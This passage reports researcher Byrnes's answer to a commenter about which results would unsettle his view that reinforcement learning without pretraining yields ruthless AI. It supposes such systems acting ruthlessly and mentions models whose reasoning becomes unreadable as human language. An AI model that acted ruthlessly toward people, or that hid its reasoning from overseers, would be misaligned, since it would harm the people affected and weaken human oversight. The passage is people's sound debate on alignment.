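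When a commenter asked what would change his mind, Byrnes described three results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a system by reinforcement learning alone, with no pretraining, and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a language model still behaved well after so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning was no longer recognisable as any human language. And he might be confused if reinforcement learning produced well-behaved models with abilities that their base models would almost never show, however cleverly people tried to elicit them. The first result would be the clearest test, because a system that had never learned from human writing couldn't have copied its kindness from us.
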